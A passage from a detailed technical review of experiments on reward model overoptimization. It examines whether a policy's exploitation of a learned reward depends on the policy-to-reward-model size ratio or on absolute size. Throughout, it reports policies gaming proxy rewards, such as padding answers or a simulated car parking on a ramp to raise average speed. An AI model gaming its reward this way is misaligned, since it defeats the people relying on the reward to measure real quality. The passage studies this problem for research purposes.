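Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, mainly to test a remedy. Their policy had 1.4B parameters and their proxy reward models had 7M, 44M and 1.3B, so the policy-to-proxy size ratio ranged from 200 down to about 1.1. The gold model was a 7B reward model trained on human preferences. They trained the proxies on 46,000 prompts, each with a pair of answers, then ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and PPO for 3,000 steps.

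Coste and colleagues made one change to the original design, flipping 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset. The original labels contained no noise, whereas people who compare answers often disagree, at rates of around 25% or more. Without the noise, they also found overoptimization hard to observe within the range of n that they had the compute to run. The best-of-n runs at n = 12,500 took about 700 hours on high-end graphics processors.

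The results resembled the original ones, and Coste and colleagues call them a qualitative reproduction. Under best-of-n, gold scores were higher with larger proxies when the data stayed fixed, and higher with more data when the proxy stayed at 44M. PPO runs with different amounts of data also overoptimized more the further they went. Coste and colleagues report no values of α and β, so their work doesn't independently confirm the logarithmic trend in β.

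Coste and colleagues give sample answers that illustrate a declining gold score. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained by PPO against a single 44M reward model named the right one, then repeatedly described it as a major hub and a popular destination for travellers from around the world. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content.

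PPO also changed the policy more slowly when the reward model was larger. Training against the 1.3B proxy ran for 6,000 steps because differences between methods showed up mostly at KL distances that the policy reached late in training. A larger reward model may therefore look safer than it is if every run stops at the same step.

### Reward models as large as the policy

The sweeps provide little evidence that a policy-to-reward-model size ratio of 1 is special. If the ratio drives overoptimization, one might expect the problem to become minor once the reward model is as large as the policy.

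Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a 1.3B policy against a 1.3B proxy reward model and scored it with a 6.7B gold model. The gold score still rose and then fell under ordinary PPO. They tested only this pair of sizes, so their results don't establish whether a larger proxy would have done better.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. One version scored each answer by averaging the scores of five reward models and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement. With noisy labels and 1.3B reward models, best-of-n answers chosen by the ensemble beat those chosen by a single reward model 73.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for 7M reward models. Each comparison is with a single model of the same size, so these win rates don't mean that overoptimization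 got worse with size. But the ensemble would have added little if a single reward model of nearly the policy's size had few errors left to exploit, so the 1.3B result shows that such models still made errors that differed from one random seed to the next, and that best-of-n selected for them.

Raychev and colleagues kept a 4B policy and varied the reward model from 0.6B to 14B, which took the policy-to-reward-model size ratio from 6.7 to 0.29. They trained the policy by online direct preference optimization (online DPO), in which the policy writes two stories for each prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and the algorithm makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. They tested one kind of reward model that gave its verdict immediately and another that wrote out its reasoning first.

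The table shows the gold rating for the larger reward models, averaged over the five best points of each run.

| Reward model size | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | not among the top runs |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

When reward models gave immediate verdicts, the policy's rating kept rising after the reward model became larger than the policy. The policy trained with the 14B reward model was rated 163 points higher than the one trained with the 4B model, so its stories would win about 72% of comparisons between the two. When reward models reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one, so size helped less consistently.

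All the runs started from the same 4B policy, so the differences in rating come from the reward models and how they were trained. But the ratings don't show clearly when each run peaked. The five runs in the table reached their highest ratings between steps 420 and 460, and the main record stops at about step 460, so some of them might have continued to improve.

### Whether size stands in for accuracy

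Gao and colleagues hypothesised that a reward model's size matters only through its accuracy, so two reward models with the same validation loss should be equally robust, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data. To test this, they plotted each proxy's validation loss against the gold score it produced at best-of-1,000, and they describe the result as weak evidence in favour. The test is also limited because it uses a single value of n, and two proxies with equal scores at n = 1,000 could diverge at larger n.

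If the hypothesis is right, absolute size matters only through accuracy. A developer could then make up for a small reward model by training it on more comparisons, and parameter count would be useful only for predicting the loss. Loss can fall fairly regularly with size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fitted the validation loss of one family of reward models as L = 0.9·N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 9%. This fit does not establish whether a lower loss makes a reward model more robust.

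Later evidence suggests that a reward model's loss alone is not enough to predict overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models on identical noise-free data, changing only the random seed. Their validation losses differed slightly, and the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Reward models with almost the same loss can therefore differ in robustness, though loss and robustness may still be related across a wider range of losses.

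Raychev and colleagues found a larger mismatch. At every size, the reward models that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than those that gave immediate verdicts. Yet with the 4B policy, the immediate-verdict models produced the higher peak at all five sizes, by 41 to 269 points, although two of the five margins were within the uncertainty of the ratings. The two kinds of reward model also differed in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

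A second test avoided that problem by comparing checkpoints of a single 4B reward model. The model agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300. The earlier checkpoint trained the better policy despite its lower accuracy. Both checkpoints had the same size, data source and training method, so neither parameter count nor accuracy can explain the ranking.

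These mismatches probably occur because validation loss averages over a fixed set of answers, while the policy keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score. Raychev and colleagues also point out that two reward models with the same average error can push a policy in different directions if they make mistakes on different pairs. They don't have the measurements to confirm that this happened in their runs.

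The gold model may also have biased the result. Like the reward models that came out ahead, it gives immediate verdicts, so they may share preferences unrelated to good writing. When a different 235B model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from training with immediate verdicts in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

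## Experiments that change only the policy's size

Enlarging the policy while keeping the reward model fixed can separate the two claims, because the larger policy should overoptimize more only under the size-ratio claim. Gao and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment alongside their sweep of reward model sizes. They optimized a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against a 12M proxy reward model, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a 3B proxy. The policy-to-reward-model size ratios were 100 and 500 with the 12M proxy, and 0.4 and 2 with the 3B proxy.

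### Two policies against one reward model

The 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, most visibly under best-of-n. But it did not overoptimize more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results with the 3B proxy were similar.

Gao and colleagues found this counterintuitive because they thought a larger policy might peak at a much shorter KL distance, as happens with a smaller reward model, or might learn more from each step of training. They tentatively offer the Bayesian explanation that a larger initial policy is only a more accurate model of the same human-written answers.

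In the fitted formulas for both methods, the KL distance of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β, so shrinking both coefficients in the same proportion lowers the peak gold score without changing the KL distance at which it occurs. For example, the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5 peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold score of 1.36. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, it still peaks at 7.4 nats, but with a gold score of 1.09. A lower β therefore doesn't mean less overoptimization when α has changed too, as it may have here.

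If a larger policy's gold score rises less and the gap between its proxy and gold scores stays the same, its proxy score must also rise less. In the model of selection on noise, one possible reason is that a larger policy's answers vary less in quality. Suppose the proxy's errors have variance 0.5, and true quality has variance 1 for the small policy and 0.8 for the large one. At the same n, the large policy then gains 14% less in gold score, and its gap is 7% wider, which could easily be described as "almost the same".

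The 6B policy also moved a shorter KL distance than the 1.2B policy in the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Without a penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the step count, so if the larger policy's KL distance were 20% lower at every step, it would need about 12% more steps to reach the peak. The larger policy therefore probably began to overoptimize at a later training step, the opposite of what the size-ratio claim predicts. The training settings could explain this, since Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO and warn that other settings might produce other trends. A nat of KL distance also may not mean the same thing for policies of different sizes.

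Gao and colleagues do not state whether they optimized both policies against the same proxy or each against a proxy trained on its own answers. If both used a proxy trained on the 1.2B policy's answers, the 6B policy's answers were less like the proxy's training data from the start, which makes the absence of extra overoptimization more impressive. If each had its own proxy, the experiment compares two reward models of equal size, each trained on answers from the policy it scored.

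The paper cautions that two policy sizes may be too few to show a trend. In a forum post announcing the paper, its first author, leogao, calls the finding "very preliminary evidence" and limits it to the scales tested. He adds that further study could matter for some models of inner optimization, the idea that a trained network may search for ways to achieve a goal. If larger networks searched better, they might find a reward model's errors sooner.

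### The size-ratio claim's prediction in numbers

The reward model sweep can be used to estimate how much a larger policy should increase overoptimization if the size-ratio claim is right. A 6B policy trained against a 3B proxy has a size ratio of 2, the same as a 1.2B policy trained against a 600M proxy, so under the claim the two pairs should overoptimize equally. In the sweep, α was constant and β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. The fivefold step from 600M to 3B therefore accounts for about log 5 / log 1,000, or 23%, of the total fall in β between 3M and 3B. Under the size-ratio claim, enlarging the policy fivefold should raise β by the same amount.

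How far the peak shifts depends on β. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and β falling from 0.5 for a 3M proxy to 0.3 for a 3B proxy. Under the absolute-size claim, the 6B policy would peak at the same distance as the 1.2B policy.

| | 12M proxy | 3B proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that gives a 1.2B policy the same ratio as the 6B policy | 2.4M | 600M |
| β for the 1.2B policy | 0.460 | 0.300 |
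| β for the 6B policy under the size-ratio claim | 0.506 | 0.347 |
| Peak for the 1.2B policy | 10.5 nats | 106 nats |
| Peak for the 6B policy under the size-ratio claim | 7.0 nats | 43 nats |

If the size ratio drove overoptimization, the larger policy's peak with the 12M proxy would be a third closer to the start. Gao and colleagues marked the peak of each policy's reinforcement learning curve for this proxy and judged the peaks' distances from the start almost equal, so a shift of a third would probably have been noticeable.

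The 3B proxy gives a weaker test, even though the predicted shift is larger. A large reward model has a low β, so its peak comes late, and a run must pass the peak to show where it is. With the values in the table, two runs that stopped at 20 nats would both still be improving, and the 6B policy's gold score would be 13% lower than the 1.2B policy's. That lower score isn't evidence for the size-ratio claim, because the 6B policy gained less for reasons other than the size ratio. Gao and colleagues describe the 3B results only as similar and give no peak distances, so most of the evidence comes from the 12M proxy.

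The proxy-gold gap provides a check even when a run hasn't passed its peak. If the proxy scores were the same for both policies, the higher β in the 12M column would widen the gap at 10 nats by about 0.17 standard deviations of the initial gold score. Gao's team found almost the same gap for both policies.

The 12M test is also weak because a 1.2B policy would need a 2.4M proxy to match its size ratio, and proxies below 3M did little better than guessing. That pairing has no usable curve, so the prediction has to extend the trend slightly beyond the sizes where it held. Taken literally, the size-ratio claim implies, implausibly, that the 6B policy would gain almost nothing from the 12M proxy, because a 2.4M proxy would be nearly useless. The tiny proxies failed because they learned almost nothing from the comparisons, and enlarging the policy doesn't erase what a 12M proxy has learned.

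The conclusion also depends on how steeply β falls. If it fell only from 0.5 to 0.4 over the sweep, the predicted shift with the 12M proxy would be from 8.7 to 7.2 nats, which might count as "almost the same". A weaker effect of policy size would also be hard to see. If policy size had half the effect of reward model size, so that b = −a/2, the 6B policy's peak in the table would move from 10.5 to 8.5 nats. The experiment is therefore evidence against policy size mattering as much as reward model size, but it doesn't show that policy size has no effect.

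### Larger policies and hand-written rewards

Nine months earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had found that larger policies often did worse. Their policies were small neural networks that controlled simulations, and their proxy rewards were formulas that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A second formula gave the true reward. They used four environments:

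- **Traffic:** the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers.
- **COVID:** the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas.
- **Riverraid:** the policy flies a plane in an Atari game.
- **Blood glucose:** the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

A proxy could be wrong by giving the right considerations the wrong weights, measuring a different quantity meant to capture the same goal, or measuring the right quantity in only part of the environment. For each proxy, the researchers varied the width and depth of the policy networks they trained, so that parameter counts spanned two to four orders of magnitude.

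| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
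| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Rewards low health risk, not low cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at some policy size, and the policy's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

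In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is high average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies learned to stop the car on the ramp. This kept the highway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but the people on the ramp never got to work, so the average commute became much longer.

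In the COVID task, the larger policy tightened restrictions earlier, before hospital numbers visibly justified it. This kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded, but the true reward also included the political damage from imposing rules without an obvious cause. The glucose task had no sudden shift. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

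A larger policy didn't always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

A wrong proxy can also agree with the true reward most of the time. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked. The correlation was usually positive, even in some cases where larger policies ended up with a lower true reward, and it was lower after training than near the start. Similarly, a reward model can agree with the gold model on a fixed set of answers and still produce a worse policy when used for training.

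### Other ways of making a policy more capable

A larger network isn't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the policy's actions and the quality of its observations while holding the proxy fixed.

In Riverraid, training longer against the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while the proxy reward kept increasing. Reward model overoptimization follows the same pattern. The table lists this proxy as one of the four harmless ones, so the amount of training can matter even where policy size doesn't.

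In the traffic task, they rounded the policy's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. In the COVID task, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward again changed little, and the true reward fell slightly.

The results for action precision and testing are the most relevant to the size-ratio claim. When a larger policy earns more proxy reward and less true reward, it may only have gone further along the same curve, as a smaller policy would have with more training. That can't explain these two cases, because the proxy reward stayed the same. The more capable policy earned less true reward for the same proxy reward, which is the effect the size-ratio claim depends on.

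### Why the two studies differ

The biggest difference is the kind of reward. A hand-written formula has no parameters and isn't trained on comparisons, so the size ratio is undefined. Its faults are also permanent and systematic. A formula that leaves out political cost does so for every policy, and it is designed so that the highest-scoring behaviour is bad. A learned reward model's errors depend on its training data, and they may be scattered widely enough that a larger policy finds no more of them than a smaller one. Experiments with hand-written rewards can show that b is sometimes positive, but not whether a larger reward model would compensate, because they have no reward model to enlarge.

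The policies also started from different places. Pan and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so the network's size affected what the policy could learn to do at all, and a behaviour such as parking on the ramp had to be discovered during training. Gao and colleagues started both policies from pretrained language models that had imitated the same human answers, and the policies stayed within a short KL distance of that start. These initial policies already gave some probability to answers that exploit the proxy, and optimization raised it.

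The range of sizes could also explain the different results. In the simulations, the largest networks were two to four orders of magnitude larger than the smallest, compared with a factor of five for the language models. A narrow range is especially uninformative when behavior shifts suddenly at a threshold, because two policies on the same side of it may look alike. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of three orders of magnitude, on a logarithmic scale, two policies that differ in size by a factor of five would fall on opposite sides of it only 23% of the time.

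The simulated policies were also tiny, which makes it hard to apply their thresholds to language models. For each task, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized policy as a trusted baseline. The baseline for the merging task with the speed proxy had a single hidden layer of four units. They tested whether a detector could identify a problematic policy by comparing that policy's actions with the baseline's. They had labelled 74 policies across five proxies, 38 of them as problematic. Every detector performed about as well as chance, or worse, on at least one proxy. The behaviour of small policies was therefore little help in predicting what larger ones would do.

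### Later experiments with language models

The InstructGPT policies all trained against a 6B reward model and spanned a much wider range of sizes than the 2022 sweep. In preliminary experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models of this size led to equally strong policies. But a finished policy's strength doesn't show whether it was stronger earlier in training, so the project offers little evidence about overoptimization.

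*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative sweep. Each medical question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, graded the answers, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that it judged the answer to meet. The policies were open Qwen2.5 language models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but because every policy had the same grader, the policy-to-grader size ratio rose 4.6-fold from the smallest policy to the largest.

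To measure exploitation, the researchers used a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the grader credited at that point but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel models rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

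A rate of zero means that every new credit was accepted by at least one panel model. Because one acceptance is enough to clear a credit, the measure probably understates the problem. It also covers only what training has just changed, so the grader's errors on the initial policy don't affect it directly.

The exploitation rate started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, while all three reached similar rewards from the grader, so the gap between the two rewards at the end of training was smaller for the larger policies. Part of this advantage may have existed before training began.

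The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. The 32B policy peaked at its final checkpoint, so it may not have reached its true peak. The smaller policies trained for longer, to steps 475 and 450. The peaks are also shallow, so small fluctuations could move them by many steps. Stopping each run when the grader's reward was highest would have lost only 0.45% to 1.81% of the best panel reward. The exploitation rate is more reliable evidence, and it did not appear to rise faster for larger policies.

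Mahmoud and colleagues designed the sweep to check whether larger policies also exploit a weak grader, and it shows that they do. It is weaker evidence for the size-ratio claim because its range of policy sizes was slightly narrower than the fivefold range of the 2022 experiment, and because the researchers compared runs by training step rather than KL distance. They also used a general-purpose language model as the grader, so its errors come from checking answers too loosely, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part. A 7B policy may already be capable enough to exploit such simple errors, which would leave a 32B policy little more to gain.

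Raychev and colleagues trained policies of 0.6B to 8B against a 4B judge that reasons before giving a verdict. Larger policies did peak earlier in one of their sweeps, but this study, too, located the peaks by training step.

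## Experiments that change both sizes

An experiment can enlarge the policy and the reward model together, keeping their size ratio at 1. If larger matched pairs overoptimize less, a + b is negative and the exact form of the size-ratio claim is wrong, though b could still be positive.

### Reward models matched to the policy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants at Anthropic in seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters. They had no gold model, so to detect when a policy had begun to exploit its reward model, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized the policy against one, the training reward model, and also scored its answers with the other, the test reward model. If the policy exploits an error specific to the training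 half, the training score rises and the test score does not. The check needs no extra labels, but it misses any error that both reward models share, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two may share some.

The check covered two sets of seven policies. In one set, every policy trained against a 52B reward model, so the size ratio ran from 1/4,000 for the 13M policy to 1 for the 52B policy. In the other set, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. In every run, the training and test scores agreed early on, but the test score was later lower than the training score. In one run plotted in detail, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples.

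Bai and colleagues then compared the two sets using a 52B test reward model. Policies trained against smaller, matched reward models eventually performed poorly. The policy-to-reward-model size ratio was 1 at both the small and large ends of the matched set, so the size-ratio claim does not explain a difference between them.

The small pairs also differed from the large ones in ways other than size. Language models of 52B parameters had written almost all of the answers in the comparisons, so a small policy's answers looked unlike the answers its reward model had trained on. Small policies were also harder to train stably, and Bai and colleagues cut some runs short. A mismatch between the policy's answers and the reward model's data could produce the same poor results at any reward model size.

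The set with the fixed 52B reward model gives some evidence about policy size. Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL distance and found roughly straight lines, which were roughly parallel for policies of different sizes. They explain the straight lines by considering a small change of size δ to the initial policy. The KL distance is at its minimum of zero at the initial policy, so it grows in proportion to δ². The initial policy has not been optimized for the score, so the score is at neither a maximum nor a minimum and grows in proportion to δ. The score therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL distance while the change remains small.

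If the lines are parallel, the same KL distance adds the same amount to the score at every policy size. Bai and colleagues suggested that a developer could then predict a large policy's final score by adding a small policy's gain to the large policy's starting score. Policy size would affect only the starting score, which is close to the absolute-size claim. But the lines plot reward model scores from before the proxy and the true reward diverge, so they don't show when each policy began to overoptimize.

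Bai and colleagues also fitted a formula for how accurately a reward model predicts people's choices about helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D / 80,000)

In the fit, doubling the number of comparisons raises reward model accuracy about twice as much as doubling the number of parameters. The fit failed on another dataset, where accuracy changed abruptly between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

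Six months later, Gao and colleagues replaced the second reward model with a larger gold model and changed one size at a time. They found that policy size made little difference, which influenced the design of later experiments. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites such a finding to justify using a single policy. Its experiments used proxies trained from 70M- and 160M-parameter language models, a 7B gold model and, in most settings, eight random seeds. Aouad and colleagues also used a single policy size. These later experiments have more data, cleaner measurements or more repetitions than the 2022 study, but they can't estimate b.

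### Policies that act as their own reward model

Some training methods have a size ratio of 1 by construction. Their starting point is the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the best policy π* gives each answer its initial probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

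where π_ref is the starting policy. The prompt term cancels when the reward model's training loss subtracts one score from another. Substituting the rest into that loss leaves a loss with only the policy in it:

loss = −log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without training a separate reward model or sampling new answers from the policy. The policy contains an implicit reward model, whose reward for an answer is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the starting policy. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

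Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in DPO and two variants. IPO replaces the log-sigmoid function with a squared penalty that pulls the difference in implicit rewards towards a fixed margin, and SLiC uses a penalty that stops once the difference reaches the margin. The researchers trained open Pythia language models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate was used in place of a gold score.

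Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance increased. Policies with a weak constraint usually did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, so their decline began well before they had seen any comparison twice. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β·log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL distance, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

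The 1B model, the smallest, overoptimized the most. At the same settings, it moved much further in KL distance than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to decline, and under IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. Since the size ratio was 1 throughout, these results match the absolute-size claim's prediction and imply that a + b is negative. They do not give separate values for a and b, because each policy is its own reward model and the two sizes cannot vary independently.

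Reliance on length may explain why small models did worse. For each model, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of an answer alone predicted the model's implicit reward. Length explained much more of the reward for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and it explained more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features of the data, such as length, which then mislead it on unfamiliar answers. A similar tendency in separate reward models would mean that larger ones are less prone to overoptimization, since they could learn subtler signs of quality.

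Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO and trained the 2.8B model again. The correction changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse, so length does not fully explain it.

They attribute part of the problem to the loss itself, which many different policies can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is smallest whenever the first two answers have gained or lost probability equally. A policy that splits its probability between them minimizes the loss, and so does one that gives nearly all its probability to the third answer, which neither comparison includes. This argument doesn't depend on the size of either model. Size may affect which solution training reaches,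 but the experiments don't test that.

The measurements are also narrower in scope than those with a separate reward model. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model keeps scoring new answers. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models larger than 6.9B parameters.

### Separate judges for online DPO

Rafailov and two co-authors later returned to a separate reward model. In the online DPO experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a judge compares two stories the policy has just written, so the judge and the policy can have different sizes. They used Alibaba's open Qwen3 models for the judges (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B) and policies (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B). The 32B gold judge rated the policies' stories.

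The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in format. Immediate-verdict judges learned by imitating the gold judge's choices, while reasoning judges learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards each output relative to others sampled for the same prompt. During policy training, the judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

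Judges of five sizes trained a 4B policy, and a 4B judge trained policies of four sizes. Both sets include the 4B/4B pair, so there are eight size pairs and, with two kinds of judge, 16 runs. Because every pair includes a 4B model, the runs can't show what happens when both sizes differ from 4B, or whether the effect of policy size depends on judge size.

In the arm that varied judge size, larger judges continued to help even when they were bigger than the 4B policy, though less consistently when they reasoned before judging.

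Raychev and colleagues fitted the gold rating across the 16 runs as a linear function of the logarithms of both sizes, with separate slopes for the two kinds of judge. The fit explains 95.2% of the variation in the average rating of each run's five best snapshots. Each slope is the number of rating points gained by doubling the corresponding size.

| | Immediate-verdict judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
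| Doubling the policy, five best snapshots | 176 | 119 |
| Doubling the judge, five best snapshots | 136 | 116 |
| Doubling the policy, single best snapshot | 186 | 113 |
| Doubling the judge, single best snapshot | 145 | 113 |

A gain of 176 points means winning about 73% of comparisons against the previous policy, and a gain of 116 means about 66%. The fit has six coefficients for only 16 runs, and Raychev and colleagues describe it as a summary of their data, not a law.

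These slopes measure quality, so they don't test either claim. A larger policy can reach a higher peak and still decline sooner. With the 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy's best rating was about 80 points above the 4B policy's, but the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320. Stopping every run at step 320 would have left the larger policy well past its peak, even though policy size has a positive slope in the table.

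The better way to divide 12B parameters between a policy and a judge also depended on the kind of judge. With judges that gave immediate verdicts, the 8B policy and 4B judge averaged 1645 over the five best snapshots, compared with 1513 for the 4B policy and 8B judge. With judges that reasoned first, the order reversed, with 1402 for the larger policy and 1488 for the larger judge. Equal parameter totals don't mean equal compute, because a reasoning judge writes far more text per verdict. Still, because the order reversed, no single rule about the size ratio gives the better division for both kinds of judge.

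Other evidence suggests that the best reward model depends on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested combinations of reward models and initial policies and found that different reward models were better for different language models. The equation for the two claims has no term for this interaction between reward model and policy.

### When the policies peaked

Raychev and colleagues report only one measure of overoptimization for enough runs to compare, which is the training step of each peak. The table orders their eight pairs by size ratio. A dash means they plotted the run but did not state the step of its peak. The last column gives the immediate-verdict judge's lead over the reasoning judge at each policy's best rating.

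| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | Peak step, immediate verdict | Peak step, reasoning | Lead of immediate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | 0.15 | – | near the end | −35 |
| 4B | 14B | 0.29 | 430 | 440 | 269 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 0.43 | – | near the end | 113 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.5 | 460 | 460 | 41 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | 420 | about 320 | 135 |
| 8B | 4B | 2 | 450 | about 130 | 302 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 2.4 | – | – | 145 |
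| 4B | 0.6B | 6.7 | – | – | 41 |

With reasoning judges, the peak came earlier as the ratio rose above 0.5. Doubling the policy from 4B to 8B with the same 4B judge made the peak come about 2.5 times earlier. The absolute-size claim predicts no change, so b appears to be positive for this measure. Among these runs, this is the clearest sign that a larger policy overoptimizes sooner.

Under the size-ratio claim, doubling the judge instead of the policy should delay the peak by the same factor of 2.5, from step 320 to about step 800. The 4B policy with the 8B judge had its highest rating at the end of the main record, at about step 460, so the peak was delayed by a factor of at least 1.4. This is consistent with the size-ratio claim, but also with a much weaker effect of judge size.

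However, the 8B policy might just have covered the same KL distance in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues can't rule this out because their KL records are unreliable. They kept only processed values, which were smoothed in at least one case. Some of these values are negative, which is impossible for a KL distance, and the researchers decline to derive a safe KL budget from them.

Comparing pairs with similar ratios but different sizes would separate the claims better. A 1.7B policy with a 4B judge (ratio 0.43) could be compared with a 4B policy with an 8B judge (0.5), and an 8B policy with a 4B judge (2) could be compared with a 4B policy with a 1.7B judge (2.4). Under the size-ratio claim, the two pairs in each comparison should peak at about the same point, whereas under the absolute-size claim, the pair with the larger judge should peak later. Raychev and colleagues don't make these comparisons,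 but their results allow part of them.

At the lower ratio, both reasoning runs peaked close to the last recorded step. The size-ratio claim predicts this agreement, but it would also occur if both true peaks lay beyond step 460, at quite different points. At the higher ratio, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, but the peak step for the 4B policy with the 1.7B judge is not stated. A peak near step 130 would favour the size-ratio claim, while a much earlier one would mean that judge size matters more than policy size.

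The ratings don't fill this gap. The fitted slopes put the larger pair ahead by about 350 points in both comparisons with immediate verdicts and by about 260 with reasoning, but these are again differences in quality. The lead of immediate-verdict judges over reasoning judges doesn't follow the ratio either. It was 113 and 41 points for the two pairs at the lower ratio and 302 and 145 at the higher one, but the uncertainty intervals overlap in both cases, and the lead at a ratio of 6.7 was as small as at 0.5.

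### Why immediate-verdict runs show no order

The four reported peaks for immediate-verdict judges all fall between steps 420 and 460, although the size ratio varies from 0.29 to 2. This is probably because of where the record ends, since a run that is still improving at that point has its highest rating near the last step.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Raychev and colleagues trained against an immediate-verdict judge with five values of β, for up to about 260 steps. The best gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, though not steadily at the values in between. The main runs used β = 0.02. Because the much weaker constraint at β = 0.002 still improved the gold rating, the main runs had probably not yet reached the amount of optimization at which quality falls.

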